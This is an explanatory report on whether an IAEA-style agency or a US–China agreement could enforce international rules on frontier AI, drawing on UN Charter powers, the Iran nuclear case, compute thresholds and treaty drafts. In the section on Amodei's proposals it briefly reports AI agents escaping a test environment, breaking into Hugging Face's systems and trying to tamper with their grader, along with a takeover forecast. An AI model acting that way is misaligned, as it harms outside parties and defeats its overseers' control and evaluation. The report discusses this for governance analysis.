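# Could a UN-style body enforce international AI rules? The record of the United Nations and nuclear arms control since 1945

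## What it means to enforce an international rule

The United Nations (UN), which 51 states founded in 1945 to keep the peace, now includes almost every state in the world. Since its founding in 1957, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is connected with the UN, has sent inspectors to check that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Some researchers and public figures, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, have suggested the IAEA as a model for governing artificial intelligence (AI). *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes most of these proposals as calling for a body that would set safety standards for advanced AI, monitor whether developers follow them and share out the benefits. Making a government obey is a separate task from setting standards and monitoring compliance, and the UN and the IAEA have decades of experience of how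 hard it is.

### Four steps

Within a country, police, courts and prisons enforce the law. No comparable institutions exist above states, so it helps to divide enforcement into four parts and ask who supplies each. There must be a rule definite enough for others to recognise a violation. Someone must check what each state is doing. Specialists call this verification. A body with recognised authority must find that a particular state has broken the rule, and then there must be a consequence. Enforcement in the strict sense is the consequence: what others do, once they know of a violation, to make the violator comply or to penalise it.

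Iran's nuclear programme illustrates each step. The rule comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. The treaty bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and requires these states to accept IAEA safeguards, meaning the accounting, monitoring and inspection of their nuclear material (VCDNP 2022). A comparable AI rule might forbid a company from training a model above a certain size without first telling its government.

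IAEA inspectors checked Iran's compliance by measuring its uranium. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) reports that by mid-2025 the agency calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. A bomb needs about 90 percent, and a 2015 agreement had limited Iran to 3.67 percent. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA has had no access to the key facilities since. The fate of the stockpile is uncertain. AI inspectors would also need access to data centres, where they would count chips and compare what they found with the owner's records of what the chips had been doing.

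The IAEA's governing board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 (The Express Tribune, 2026). In an AI regime, some board would have to rule that a training run had broken the limit and that a particular government was responsible.

The consequence for Iran was sanctions. The UN Security Council imposed them over the country's nuclear programme and in 2006 created a committee to oversee them, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Wasil credits those sanctions with starting the negotiations that led to the 2015 agreement, in which Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. Governments now dispute whether the sanctions are in force. The United States, Britain, France and Germany say they were restored in 2025 through a clause in the 2015 agreement, but Russia and China deny that the European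 powers had the right to use it. For AI, Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes a consequence that would not need the Security Council. Exporters would refuse to supply advanced chips to any state whose AI regulation an international agency had not certified.

### Who can do what at the UN

Every member state has one vote in the General Assembly, which can discuss almost anything. But under Articles 10 to 14 of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, it can only make recommendations on peace and security. It must refer any such question that needs action to the Security Council, and it may not make recommendations on a dispute that the Council is handling unless the Council asks. The Assembly does decide how much each member pays towards the UN's budget, but that power is narrow, and an AI rule that rested on an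 Assembly resolution alone would be advisory.

The Security Council can give orders because all UN members agree, in Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, to carry out its decisions. It has five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) and ten others that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Under Chapter V of the Charter, a decision of substance needs nine votes in favour, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". This rule gives each permanent member a veto, which was a condition of the strongest states of 1945 joining. In practice, a permanent member must vote against a decision to block it. *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, in its section "Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement", describes a 2020 resolution that passed with one permanent member in favour and the other four abstaining.

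Procedural questions also need nine votes, but they cannot be vetoed. Two votes on Iran in autumn 2026 show the difference this makes. On 17 September, the Council voted 11 to 2, with 2 abstentions, for a US draft to keep a panel of experts monitoring the sanctions, but Russia and China vetoed it (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). On 27 October, the Council voted on whether to hold a meeting about Iran's nuclear file. The count was the same and Russia and China were again opposed, according to the Iranian newspaper Kayhan's *نشست شورای امنیت سازمان ملل در پی ارجاع پرونده ایران از آژانس* (2026), but the motion passed because it was procedural.

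A party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on settling it peacefully under Chapter VI of the UN Charter, but not when the Council votes on sanctions or force under Chapter VII. A permanent member can therefore veto sanctions against itself. This matters for AI because the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are both permanent members.

Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter lays out the Council's strongest powers in sequence:

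- Article 39 is about findings. The Council determines whether there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". Breaking a treaty does not count automatically, so the Council would have to decide that a forbidden training run, say, amounted to a threat to the peace.
- Article 41 covers measures short of force. The Council can tell members to cut trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations with a state, wholly or in part.
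- Under Article 42 it can turn to blockades and other military operations, if it considers that the milder measures have failed or would fail.

The Security Council has no troops of its own. Article 43 of the UN Charter called for member states to sign agreements making forces available to it, but according to Harvard Law School's *Arts 43–47 Primer* (2024), Cold War pressures prevented even one such agreement. The Council therefore has to rely on states that are willing to lend their forces. Sanctions also depend on member states, which carry out the Council's decisions under Article 48 through their own banks, ports and customs officers.

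### From the inspector to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute connects the agency to this system through a series of reports. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the agency's Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The board calls on the state to remedy the non-compliance at once and reports it to all the agency's members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. Diplomats call the report to the Security Council a referral.

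The IAEA Statute uses the word "shall" for every step from the inspectors' report to the referral to the Security Council, which makes the steps legally binding, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* points out. But the Statute neither defines non-compliance nor gives criteria for recognising it. The Arms Control Association also notes that the board, a political body of 35 governments, therefore decides whether what the inspectors describe counts as non-compliance and when to report it to the Security Council. In Iran's case, almost fifteen months passed between the finding of June 2025 and the referral of 9 September 2026. The board voted for the referral by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions; Russia, China and Niger voted against. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, told Gauquelin and Zappei that the referral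 was "an exercise in futility", since Russia and China could block any sanctions in the Council.

The IAEA can impose only limited penalties itself, so Wasil is nearly right that it does not punish countries. If a state fails to correct a violation within a reasonable time, the board can cut off the agency's technical help and ask for the return of equipment and material. The agency's members can also suspend a persistent violator's rights of membership by a two-thirds vote. These penalties matter mainly to states that want the agency's help. For anything heavier, the agency depends on the Security Council or on governments acting on their own.

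### What AI rules would cover

The proposals mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. To train such a model, developers use specialised chips to process huge amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The computing power this takes is called compute, and is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run.

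Limits on large training runs are the AI rules most like nuclear controls. In the mildest version, a company notifies its government before starting a run. Belfield describes how governments could go on to require a risk assessment and eventually prior approval, which regulators already require for rocket launches. Wasil summarises a much stricter proposal by Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor who has chaired the UK's AI Safety Institute. Under it, a single international laboratory would do all research on superintelligence, and states would prohibit such research everywhere else.

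Testing rules would apply later in a model's life, before its release. Developers would share their safety results, independent bodies would run their own tests, and a regulator could block the release until the model passed. Incident reporting would require less of states. The precedent is the IAEA's emergency centre, which spreads information quickly in a nuclear crisis and lets countries request help. Other rules would ban certain uses of AI, whatever the size of the model.

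Compliance is easier to check for some of these rules than for others. Anyone with a copy of a finished model and fairly modest hardware can put it to a forbidden use almost anywhere. Training a frontier model has needed buildings full of scarce chips, so most proposals for inspection start from chips and data centres. Belfield argues that this equipment is big, costly and countable, and comes from very few suppliers. At many steps of the AI supply chain only one to three companies can do the work, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield expected that by 2030 the largest training run might draw 5 gigawatts, as much electricity as a city of a million people. A developer can also estimate compute before training begins, whereas a model's dangerous abilities often come to light only afterwards. These advantages led to the compute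 threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. In 2024 Belfield described 10<sup>26</sup> operations as the emerging standard.

The case for controlling AI through chips assumes, as Belfield acknowledges, that the most capable models will continue to be those developed with the most compute. If better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with far less compute, or if developers learn to spread training across many small sites, a compute threshold will miss more of the models it was meant to cover, and inspectors will have less to inspect.

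### AI treaties in December 2026

The nearest thing to an international AI law is the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of European states, separate from the European Union (EU), but it also opened this treaty to countries outside Europe. When Albania signed in June 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) described the convention as the first legally binding treaty aimed at keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

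The Council of Europe's AI convention is not yet in force. Five signatories must ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council, and then at least three months must pass. In late October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty register (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China or Russia. Only the EU had ratified it, in May, so the convention could not take effect before 2027.

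The treaty that has come closest to binding states on AI is not yet in force, and its articles on follow-up and disputes provide for no international inspections or fines. If it took effect, each party would have to report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. Each would also have to set up its own body to oversee compliance, which the Council of Europe's explanatory report places within that party's own legal system. Parties would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty excludes national defence and most research and development on systems not yet available for use, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. A frontier training run could fall under any of these exceptions.

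There are three main proposals for what should supply the rest. The first is an international AI agency whose own inspectors would report violations, much as the IAEA's do. The second is an agreement that the leading AI powers, above all the United States and China, would make and enforce among themselves. The third is to leave enforcement to national governments, each applying its own law to the companies within its reach. Supporters of these proposals disagree about what made the UN work where it did, why an attempt at international control of atomic energy failed in 1946 when later efforts partly succeeded, and how much the UN achieved when inspectors reported a violation. They also disagree about whether anyone can check AI development well enough to detect cheating, what could make the strongest states keep a promise, and whether those states would agree to anything in time.

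## The case for an international AI agency with inspectors

Supporters of an international AI agency point out that a dangerous model can do harm far from the country that trained it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) lists several ways this could happen: people abroad can use many models over the internet or download them, thieves might copy models that companies keep private, and a terrorist could release an AI-designed pathogen on another continent. Even a government that regulates its own companies well is therefore exposed to harm from poorly regulated companies elsewhere.

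Promises between governments do not solve this, because a government that suspects others of letting their companies cut corners has commercial and military reasons to do the same. Belfield argues that states will want independent confirmation that their rivals are keeping to the agreed standards, and that an agency with monitors and eventually inspectors could provide it.

The IAEA is the main evidence that rivals can accept a common inspectorate. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, wrote in July 2026 that nuclear capability in 1953 was concentrated in the United States and the Soviet Union, and that any joint arrangement looked politically impossible. The agency opened in 1957. Accascina thinks both sides had concluded that they were better off seeing each other's work than hiding their own. By Belfield's count, 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to the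 IAEA.

This precedent is weaker than Accascina suggests. The NPT requires inspections of the states that gave up nuclear weapons, not of the superpowers' weapons plants, so Washington and Moscow had mostly agreed to inspections of other countries. Belfield notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, and that the first agreements, in the early 1970s, relied on satellites and intelligence instead. An AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, because most frontier AI comes from there.

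### From OpenAI's proposal to the 2026 debate

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI published *Governance of Superintelligence*, which proposed an authority modelled on the IAEA. According to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* (2026), the authority could "inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards" and restrict how widely companies deployed a system. It would deal with existential risks and leave other questions to individual countries.

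Belfield reports that the Pope and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, were among those who raised the idea that year, but that nobody had yet worked out a substantive design. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of the literature, lists the common objections: the IAEA has had trouble with enforcement, private companies play a large part in AI, and governments share no sense of danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. To the last objection, Belfield replies that governments can test each new generation of models and so replace speculation about the danger with evidence.

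In the Financial Times on 2 July 2026, Altman instead proposed a US-led forum of governments, independent technical experts and others. Four days later, Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, objected that his plan left out the UN. Simon Chesterman, of the National University of Singapore, and Wendy Hall, of the University of Southampton, had both worked on the UN's advisory body on AI. They argue that most states cannot regulate frontier AI alone and will end up importing rules they had no say in making. They also argue that companies' voluntary commitments cannot replace public authority.

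Chesterman and Hall want an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would maintain a shared body of evidence, support common standards for testing, monitoring and incident reporting, and help governments strengthen their own regulators. It would not license every model. A coalition of willing states, perhaps including Britain, France, India, Japan and the Gulf states, could start it so that the United States and China could not delay it at the outset. This would make the agency much easier to found, but it would have few frontier training runs to examine until at least one of those two countries joined. Chesterman and Hall also give it no power to restrict a model or penalise a government, which makes their proposal milder on enforcement than OpenAI's of 2023.

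Accascina complains that the UN's reports, recommendations and summits focus on what he calls the demand side of AI, meaning its effects on societies and the spread of its benefits. On the supply side, where companies train, test and release frontier models, the UN has no technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work and no arrangement for evaluating training runs. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) describes the same gap at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states and deep expertise but cannot make an AI company in San Francisco submit its chemical-weapons tests for outside review.

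National governments have acted in the absence of an international agency. Accascina cites a 2026 US export-control order that took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let about a hundred American institutions have it. British and American government institutes also test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the developers, and Accascina asks why the other 191 states should not have the same assurance. He would start with a small UN evaluation unit, assembled from existing UN bodies, and invite the companies to extend their British and American agreements to it. That would be cheap and quick, but a company could withdraw at any time.

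Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian diplomat nominated by Tonga to succeed Guterres, called on 16 September 2026 for the world to regulate AI like nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). In the fuller Lithuanian version of the interview, Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she said that the work had to start now and that the United States and China must reach an agreement, but she named no agency and no means of enforcement. She conceded that the Security Council's paralysis was a problem but did not commit to changing which states hold the veto. Rafael Grossi, a rival candidate who has led the IAEA, doubts that its model would suit AI at all, according to Legit.ng's *UN secretary-general race*.

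### How an agency would work

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes a more detailed design, which starts with declarations. A developer would state how much compute it had used in training, the type and size of the model, which safety tests it had completed, and any limits on where and how people could use the model. The chips would produce signed logs, which the agency's staff would compare with the declarations at scheduled reviews. The agency would look more closely if chip use did not match the declared work, a credible outsider reported a breach, a report failed to arrive, or a training run crossed an agreed compute threshold.

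Belfield would limit physical inspections to the largest data centres. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips for signs that someone had tampered with the monitoring equipment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, goes further and proposes a technical body with separate divisions for tracking chips and their manufacture, verifying how owners use them, and controlling research. The draft also borrows the "challenge inspection" from the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to Wasil, the OPCW can launch such an inspection with as little as 12 hours' notice.

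Designs differ on whether the agency should deal with companies directly. Belfield's agency would monitor companies and data centres, and might eventually inspect them itself. Trager, Harack and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify countries instead. National regulators would supervise the companies, and the organisation would judge whether each country's regulation met a minimum standard. They argue that this would keep foreign inspectors away from industrial secrets and let regulators react faster. Trager renewed the argument in a December 2026 article for *Foreign Affairs*, saying that governments could set up such a standards body within months. He saw little hope at present of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development.

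Certifying countries gives other states less assurance than inspection does. Anyone can read a country's laws, but the laws do not show what its companies are doing. The 2023 version also covers only civilian AI, which excludes systems built under direct state authority for military or intelligence purposes. A government could be certified and still train a forbidden model in a military data centre. An agency with inspectors would have the same gap unless its treaty let them into those data centres.

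Gomes sets out the penalties as a ladder:

1. After a first breach, the violator must put the problem right and accept closer monitoring.
2. If the breach continues, the agency suspends certification, which restricts the violator's connections with computing infrastructure inside the scheme.
3. Serious or repeated violations go to a multilateral enforcement body, much as the IAEA's board refers cases to the Security Council.
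4. Participating states may then impose export controls and cut off access to shared computing.

Other designs would act more directly on the companies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that regulators fine data centres and seize illicit chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes letting a network of national AI safety institutes pause a model's development if they judged the risks unacceptable. Other proposals call for chips that stop working unless someone renews a time-limited licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes these licences as still needing research, while export controls on chips are already in operation.

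### Who votes, and whether a great power can block a finding

A common objection is that the strongest members would capture the agency. The draft treaty on superintelligence shows how this could happen. Its Executive Council, which resembles the IAEA's board and would include the United States and China, would appoint the Director-General. The council could also stop a case by refusing to approve a challenge inspection, or veto the technical body's recommendations afterwards.

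In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Jianyun Huang, a law researcher at Sun Yat-sen University in China, develops a Chinese proposal for a world AI organisation into a treaty body. Every member would have an equal vote to keep the technologically advanced states from dominating it, and no single great power could block a decision. But the leading states could bargain for more weight in the separate bodies Huang proposes for testing frontier models and sharing compute, each of which would have its own voting rules. Trager, Harack and colleagues take a middle course, with a board of frontier states, other states, technical experts and civil society.

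The IAEA's experience suggests that powerful states need not control whether an agency finds a violation. Its board voted in September 2026 to refer Iran to the Security Council, as Gauquelin and Zappei reported, although Russia and China voted against. Both countries can still veto penalties in the Security Council, and *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) recommends that AI governance include safeguards to stop powerful states from shielding themselves. The obvious safeguard is to let a majority make findings and to keep penalties out of the Security Council.

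The United States and China, however, would have less reason to join a body in which states without frontier AI could outvote them. They might also fear losing their secrets. Trager, Harack and colleagues warn that some governments may try to use the monitors to obtain frontier laboratories' technology. Gomes would require several parties to sign each order to switch off chips, to keep one government from misusing that power. Each party would have a veto if all of them had to sign, but if a quorum were enough, the strongest states would again have to accept that others could overrule them.

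### What states without frontier AI would get

In exchange for renouncing nuclear weapons, states received access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. Belfield would have an AI agency, like the IAEA, both spread AI's benefits and guard against its misuse.

Access to computing would be the most valuable benefit for members, because so few countries have it. Gomes cites research that found AI chips in the public cloud facilities of only 30 countries, and an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China about 15 percent. Huang proposes a shared pool of compute and a fund, financed by the advanced states, to transfer technology. In July 2026 Guterres said he would urge the General Assembly to create a Global Fund for AI to spread skills, data and affordable computing,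 according to AFP's *World must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future, warns UN chief* (2026). Members would also get the assurance that Accascina describes. Trager, Harack and colleagues suggest the organisation could monitor companies on behalf of governments that lack the staff to do so.

In return, these countries would apply the agency's standards at home and refuse to host training runs that evaded them. Most would give up little now, since they could not train a frontier model anyway. Countries with money and ambition would give up more. Belfield thinks Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent limits on their chip imports, and he accepts that critics could call the scheme unfair, as they do the NPT, for dividing states into those that may hold a dangerous capability and those that may not. The offer of access is also less attractive than it was for nuclear power, because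 some developers publish capable trained models, known as open-weight models, that any government can download and run without promising anything in return.

### An agency without force of its own

The other objection is that an agency could find violations and then do nothing about them. The IAEA depends on others to impose any heavy penalty, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that the most worrying states can decline its most intrusive inspections, because the protocol providing for them is voluntary. The OPCW did suspend Syria's privileges in 2021 for violating the Chemical Weapons Convention, but stricter measures failed in the Security Council, where Russia supported Syria, as Wasil recounts.

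Supporters reply that countries could punish a violator by cutting off its supply of advanced chips, which would require neither soldiers nor the Security Council. These chips become outdated within a few years or even months, so a country cannot rely on a stockpile, and Belfield expects that one without new supplies would soon fall behind the frontier. Exporters could restore supply once the country complied. To stop governments from shirking enforcement, Trager, Harack and colleagues would require each country to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it could gain certification. The restrictions would then apply by default, and states would need to act together to spare a violator.

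Some chips would still reach a country under such a penalty. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a highly capable model in January 2025 despite severe export restrictions. The threat would matter most to countries that import all their advanced chips. China has worked under American controls since 2022, so the scheme would be more of an inducement for China. Belfield notes that it would offer a way to loosen those controls in exchange for verified assurances. The countries best placed to penalise the United States would be its own allies. Trager's article lists Dutch lithography machines, German optics, South Korean memory and Japanese materials among the goods that members could withhold, but those governments would have to withhold them from the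 country they rely on for defence.

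## The case for an agreement enforced by the leading AI powers

An inspectorate could report that the United States or China had broken a rule on AI, but few other states could punish either of them. Some advocates therefore want those two governments to make the first agreement and enforce it, with any international body working for them. Nur Laiq, in *Want AI Regulation?*, puts a US–China deal ahead of other regulation and compares the present competition to a nuclear build-up run by private laboratories. Advocates usually cite nuclear history as the precedent. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison credit American leadership with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, which only nine states had almost eight decades after Hiroshima. The United States had Soviet help in that effort and would need China's help to control AI.

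The most detailed version of the idea is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published in November 2025 by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety group. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years. An agreement would therefore need both powers at the start and nearly every other state soon afterwards. Scher and colleagues expect most governments to follow the two leaders, some for security and access to AI chips, others under threat of sanctions.

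### Limits on training, chips and research

The draft would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every intellectual task, until developers could build it safely. Scher and colleagues think this might take decades. Their rules for training depend on the number of operations in the run:

- Below 10<sup>22</sup> operations, a developer needs no permission.
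- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, the coalition's technical staff must first see the code, the training data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10<sup>24</sup>, training is forbidden, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

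The ban would begin at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the 10<sup>26</sup> that Belfield described as the emerging standard for regulation. DeepSeek's V3 model, which anyone can download, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit. People could keep using those models, but nobody could retrain one with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Scher and colleagues call these limits best guesses and set them low as a precaution.

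To prevent secret training, each member would have 120 days to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and either move it to a declared site or declare its current one. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect hobbyists. A developer with that many chips would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, which would take under three hours with 100,000 H100s. Gathering the chips would let other members monitor them and, as a last resort, disable them. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them.

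The coalition would also track new chips from the factory to a declared site. Most of these chips come from Taiwan, whose status China disputes. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States, although Taiwan is not a party to the NPT. They suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

Better algorithms would gradually defeat these limits. The draft's commentary cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, an ability that now takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to reach would take only 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years. Members would therefore have to ban or monitor research into better AI chips, more efficient training of general-purpose AI, and training spread over many small sites. Work on specific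 applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it would be feasible here because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, and American and Chinese officials could interview them and track their employment. But Scher and colleagues also estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and they acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different approach to AI without anyone noticing.

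### Judging and punishing a violation

A member that suspected another of a violation would first ask for an explanation. The suspected government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer did not settle the matter, the complaint would go to the Executive Council, which at first would have only the United States and China as members. The council could demand extra monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

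The council needs consensus for any such decision. If either the United States or China accused the other, the accused country would have to agree to the finding against it. The draft lacks even an equivalent of the UN Charter's limited rule on abstention.

The draft instead gives each member a right to act alone. Any member with credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence, or breaking the limits meant to prevent it, may sabotage the work by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. Unless time is too short, it should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the action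 afterwards.

Scher and colleagues base this right on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". They extend it to pre-emptive strikes, arguing that superintelligence would endanger everyone and might arrive too fast for any other response. Many governments would dispute that reading. A small country could expect the two strongest states in the world to carry out the threat of such strikes. But between the United States and China, enforcement would depend on whether each believed that the other would attack the data centres of a nuclear-armed rival.

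Countries that refused to join would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, although they could still rent computing in the coalition's monitored data centres. They could also face Protective Actions under a treaty they had never signed. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters during that year, and other members could still attack it after it left if it resumed forbidden work. Scher and colleagues were thinking of North Korea, which left the NPT and continued its weapons programme despite UN sanctions.

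### The drafters' own doubts

Scher and colleagues thought their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. They warned that new ways of developing AI could undermine it, especially ones that needed fewer chips or improved a model by letting it compute for longer when answering. They left out strict controls on the use of finished models because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. If models could automate that research, they wrote, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would require more invasive measures.

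That point may already have come. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Amodei has seen this at first hand as chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A treaty written now would need controls that the 2025 draft deliberately omitted.

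The drafters also acknowledge political obstacles. They believe that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt, and that the United States would lose its technological lead under the agreement. They sketch a gradual route, which they call hypothetical. The two governments would begin with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. They would then make confidential yearly disclosures about their most consequential AI systems and give advance notice of large training runs. Binding limits would follow only after that. Earlier arms control developed in a similar way, but the early stages of this route would carry no penalties, and AI would continue to improve in the meantime.

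### Amodei's three steps

Amodei wants to slow AI development without halting it, to give developers time to make each model safe and outsiders time to check. He cites the faster pace of development and an incident in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing with their usual safeguards switched off escaped from an isolated test environment, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the program grading them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar aims could take over much of the internet's computing equipment. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that Amodei's essay does not explain how he reached that forecast from a test without safeguards.

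The first step is to place outside evaluators inside each frontier company, with access like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. The precedent is bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic immediately committed to this and asked governments to require it of competitors. OpenAI soon promised the same, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that the companies have since given evaluators less than full access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

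Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Competition law may forbid such a pact between rivals, so they would need their governments' help. The last step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of ambition for this coordination, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

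At the third level, governments would limit how fast AI could improve itself. The limit would be modelled on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which led the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their numbers of ballistic missile launchers in 1972. The New Indian Express doubts the comparison because satellites can count missiles, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether its AI is training a successor or answering users' questions.

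Amodei returned to the subject in late November 2026 and announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the new essay called for laws to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. National governments would enforce such laws, so this part of the plan needs no treaty. Amodei still described a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Mowshowitz wishes the essay had made clear whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it.

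### Should China be a partner or a rival?

Scher and colleagues would make China a founder with a veto, while Amodei would approach it as a rival, from a position of strength. Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) reports that the September essay called for tighter American controls on chip exports and action against Chinese laboratories that train their models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic has likewise argued in its policy work that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

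After a trip to China, Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in the New York Times that the chip controls had failed, according to The Wire China. He said the United States should make a safety deal with China, as it did with the Soviet Union on nuclear weapons. According to a summary of his argument in Financial Radars' *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China*, Chinese companies' models are only months behind because the companies rent data centres abroad, combine large numbers of older chips and quickly copy American advances. Washington should therefore offer to drop the controls in return for a joint strategy to keep advanced AI out of rogue hands, in an AI counterpart to the NPT.

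Mallaby and Amodei largely agree on the size of the gap. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Mallaby takes that as proof that the controls do not work, while Amodei sees a lead worth defending, large enough to let American companies take reasonable precautions. The size of the gap alone doesn't show who is right, because nobody knows how small it would be if China had been free to buy the best chips.

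Mallaby's analogy also has a weakness. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that the IAEA polices a fairly clear line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons, whereas the same AI model can advance scientific research and help someone kill. A treaty could not easily share a model's scientific uses with other countries while withholding its lethal ones. The 2025 draft avoids this difficulty by limiting how capable new models may become, but that means giving up many of the benefits.

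Some American analysts reject China as a partner altogether. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat, knowing that American companies would have to obey a treaty that Chinese ones could ignore. This is a serious objection to an agreement that rests on promises. It has less force against the 2025 draft if the American inspectors whom the draft would put in Chinese data centres could detect cheating there. China hawks also disagree about a treaty. NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* quotes one, the AI policy analyst Jeremie Harris, as concluding in July 2026 that a treaty with China would have to be "on the table".

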